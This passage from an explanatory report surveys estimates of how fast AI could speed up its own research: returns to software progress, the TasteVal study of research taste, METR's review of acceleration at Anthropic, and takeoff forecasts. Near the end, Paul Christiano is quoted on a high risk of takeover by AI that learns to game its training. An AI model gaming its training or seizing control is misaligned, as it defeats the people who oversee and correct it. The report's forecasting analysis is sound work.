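In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden take r to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that software progress will become 2 to 32 times as fast when AI first takes over all the research, with a median of 8. They give a 60% chance that the explosion will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years.

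The initial jump in speed can matter more than r. An eightfold jump would shorten the first doubling in the table from 12 months to six weeks. Even with an r of 0.8, efficiency would then double five times in eleven months before the slowdown became severe. So even if Thorstad is right that progress would eventually slow, AI software could still become 32 times as efficient within a year.

### New estimates from 2026

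Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that r treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a strong one. On the usual approach, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, so he separates how efficiently AI does the research tasks it can do from how many research tasks it can do.

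Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do hold up the rest, and if only capability improves, the same amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, where anything above 1 is enough. The estimates are very uncertain, and both returns were high enough in 49% of his simulations.

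A return of 1.07 is barely explosive, since by the formula above each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so his 49% does not answer the objection that a lack of full-size experiments would stop the process. His result does show that the rate of efficiency improvement needs to be measured, since published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

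Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI speeds up the next one. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1, so the next doubling requires twice as much research. To keep up the pace, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research output, or raise it by about 15% per point.

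They estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the real figure has been about 9%. The 4.5 points then raise research output by only half, and the next doubling takes a third longer than the last. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

They also warn that if AI improves only some parts of the process, progress may jump and then stall. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good its programmers are.

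### Choosing better experiments

If computing power limits AI research, a researcher who learns more from each experiment is as useful as extra chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, which is part of what AI researchers call research taste, using eight open-ended problems on subjects such as choosing training data. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same for every attempt, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

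Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. If the expert took 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model took 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

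These results are direct evidence that better thinking can replace some computing. In Greenblatt's formula, using computing 2.3 times as efficiently makes software progress about 45% faster. More thinking by the same model may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain. The model used some of the extra thinking to predict results and to decide in advance when to abandon an experiment.

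Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. So the recent jump is in how quickly models reach a good result, rather than in how much they improve on it afterwards.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most combined or adjusted known methods. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so the lack of invention may reflect the limits of one chip and 40 hours more than a weakness of the models. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance, a basic part of science. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

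Real research also lacks the quick, clear scores that TasteVal provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, and that may be the hardest part of research to automate.

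### What has happened inside AI companies

Estimates of how much AI has already sped up research vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 within a few months. Cunningham and colleagues list higher figures. Technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers added each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The figures are highest for the measures closest to writing code, as in other kinds of software work.

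METR examined Anthropic's research directly in October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check this judgment well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

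METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. In his post about Anthropic, Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress without more computing. If computing also doubled, they would only have to be twice as productive. Tadepalli infers this growth in computing from the company's incentives, so his figure is also uncertain.

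The split matters for forecasts of a software explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed. If half of today's acceleration comes from new chips, a software explosion would lack that half. Companies could settle what the split is by publishing how they use their computing power, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting such figures regularly.

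Progress can also speed up without faster researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A single good idea can speed up progress for a while even if researchers don't find the next one any sooner.

### Takeoff forecasts in late 2026

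In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI can do all the coding, the length of the takeoff depends mainly on how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. With the settings the group's Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, the median date for superintelligence was mid-2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn put in their own estimate of how quickly taste improves, the median moved to late 2028. The chance that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skills they didn't measure improve just as quickly as those they did.

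Davidson's earlier 2023 forecast was slower because it assumed that AI would take over tasks gradually and that the remaining human work would slow progress. Its median estimate was about three years between AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work, by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. Forethought's later estimates start when AI can already do all AI research, so they leave out that gradual stage.

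Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who defines a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, as saying in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His warning concerns a takeover by AI that learns to game its training, not a takeoff, so it doesn't imply any particular speed of research.

| Forecaster | Speed multiplier | Main bottleneck | Timing |
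|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Researchers 50 times as fast as people in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027* | Computing for experiments, and research taste | Median of mid-2030 for superintelligence |
| Forethought | Software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, median 8 | Diminishing returns and the limits of software | 60% chance of over three years' progress in under one |
| Christiano | None given | None given | High risk of takeover within three years |
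| Cunningham and colleagues | No fixed multiplier: 9% more research output per index point | Diminishing returns, with computing and data as possible limits | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, but possible soon |
| Thorstad | None given | Harder ideas, and resources that can't keep growing | No date, but doubts that growth would keep accelerating |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None given | Real-world testing and adoption | Decades for AI to transform society |

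The 50-fold multiplier measures how much faster each researcher works, while Forethought's eightfold multiplier measures how much faster software improves after allowing for bottlenecks. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, which gives both kinds of figure, researchers work 50 times as fast but improve algorithms only about 20 times as fast.

Overall AI progress would speed up by less than software progress, because it also depends on chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops that could each drive an intelligence explosion: AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chip factories. A new chip design takes months to manufacture, and a new factory usually takes years to build. If a lack of computing power stalled software progress, even very fast researchers would have to wait for one of the two slower loops, unless they also found quicker ways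 to make chips or build factories.
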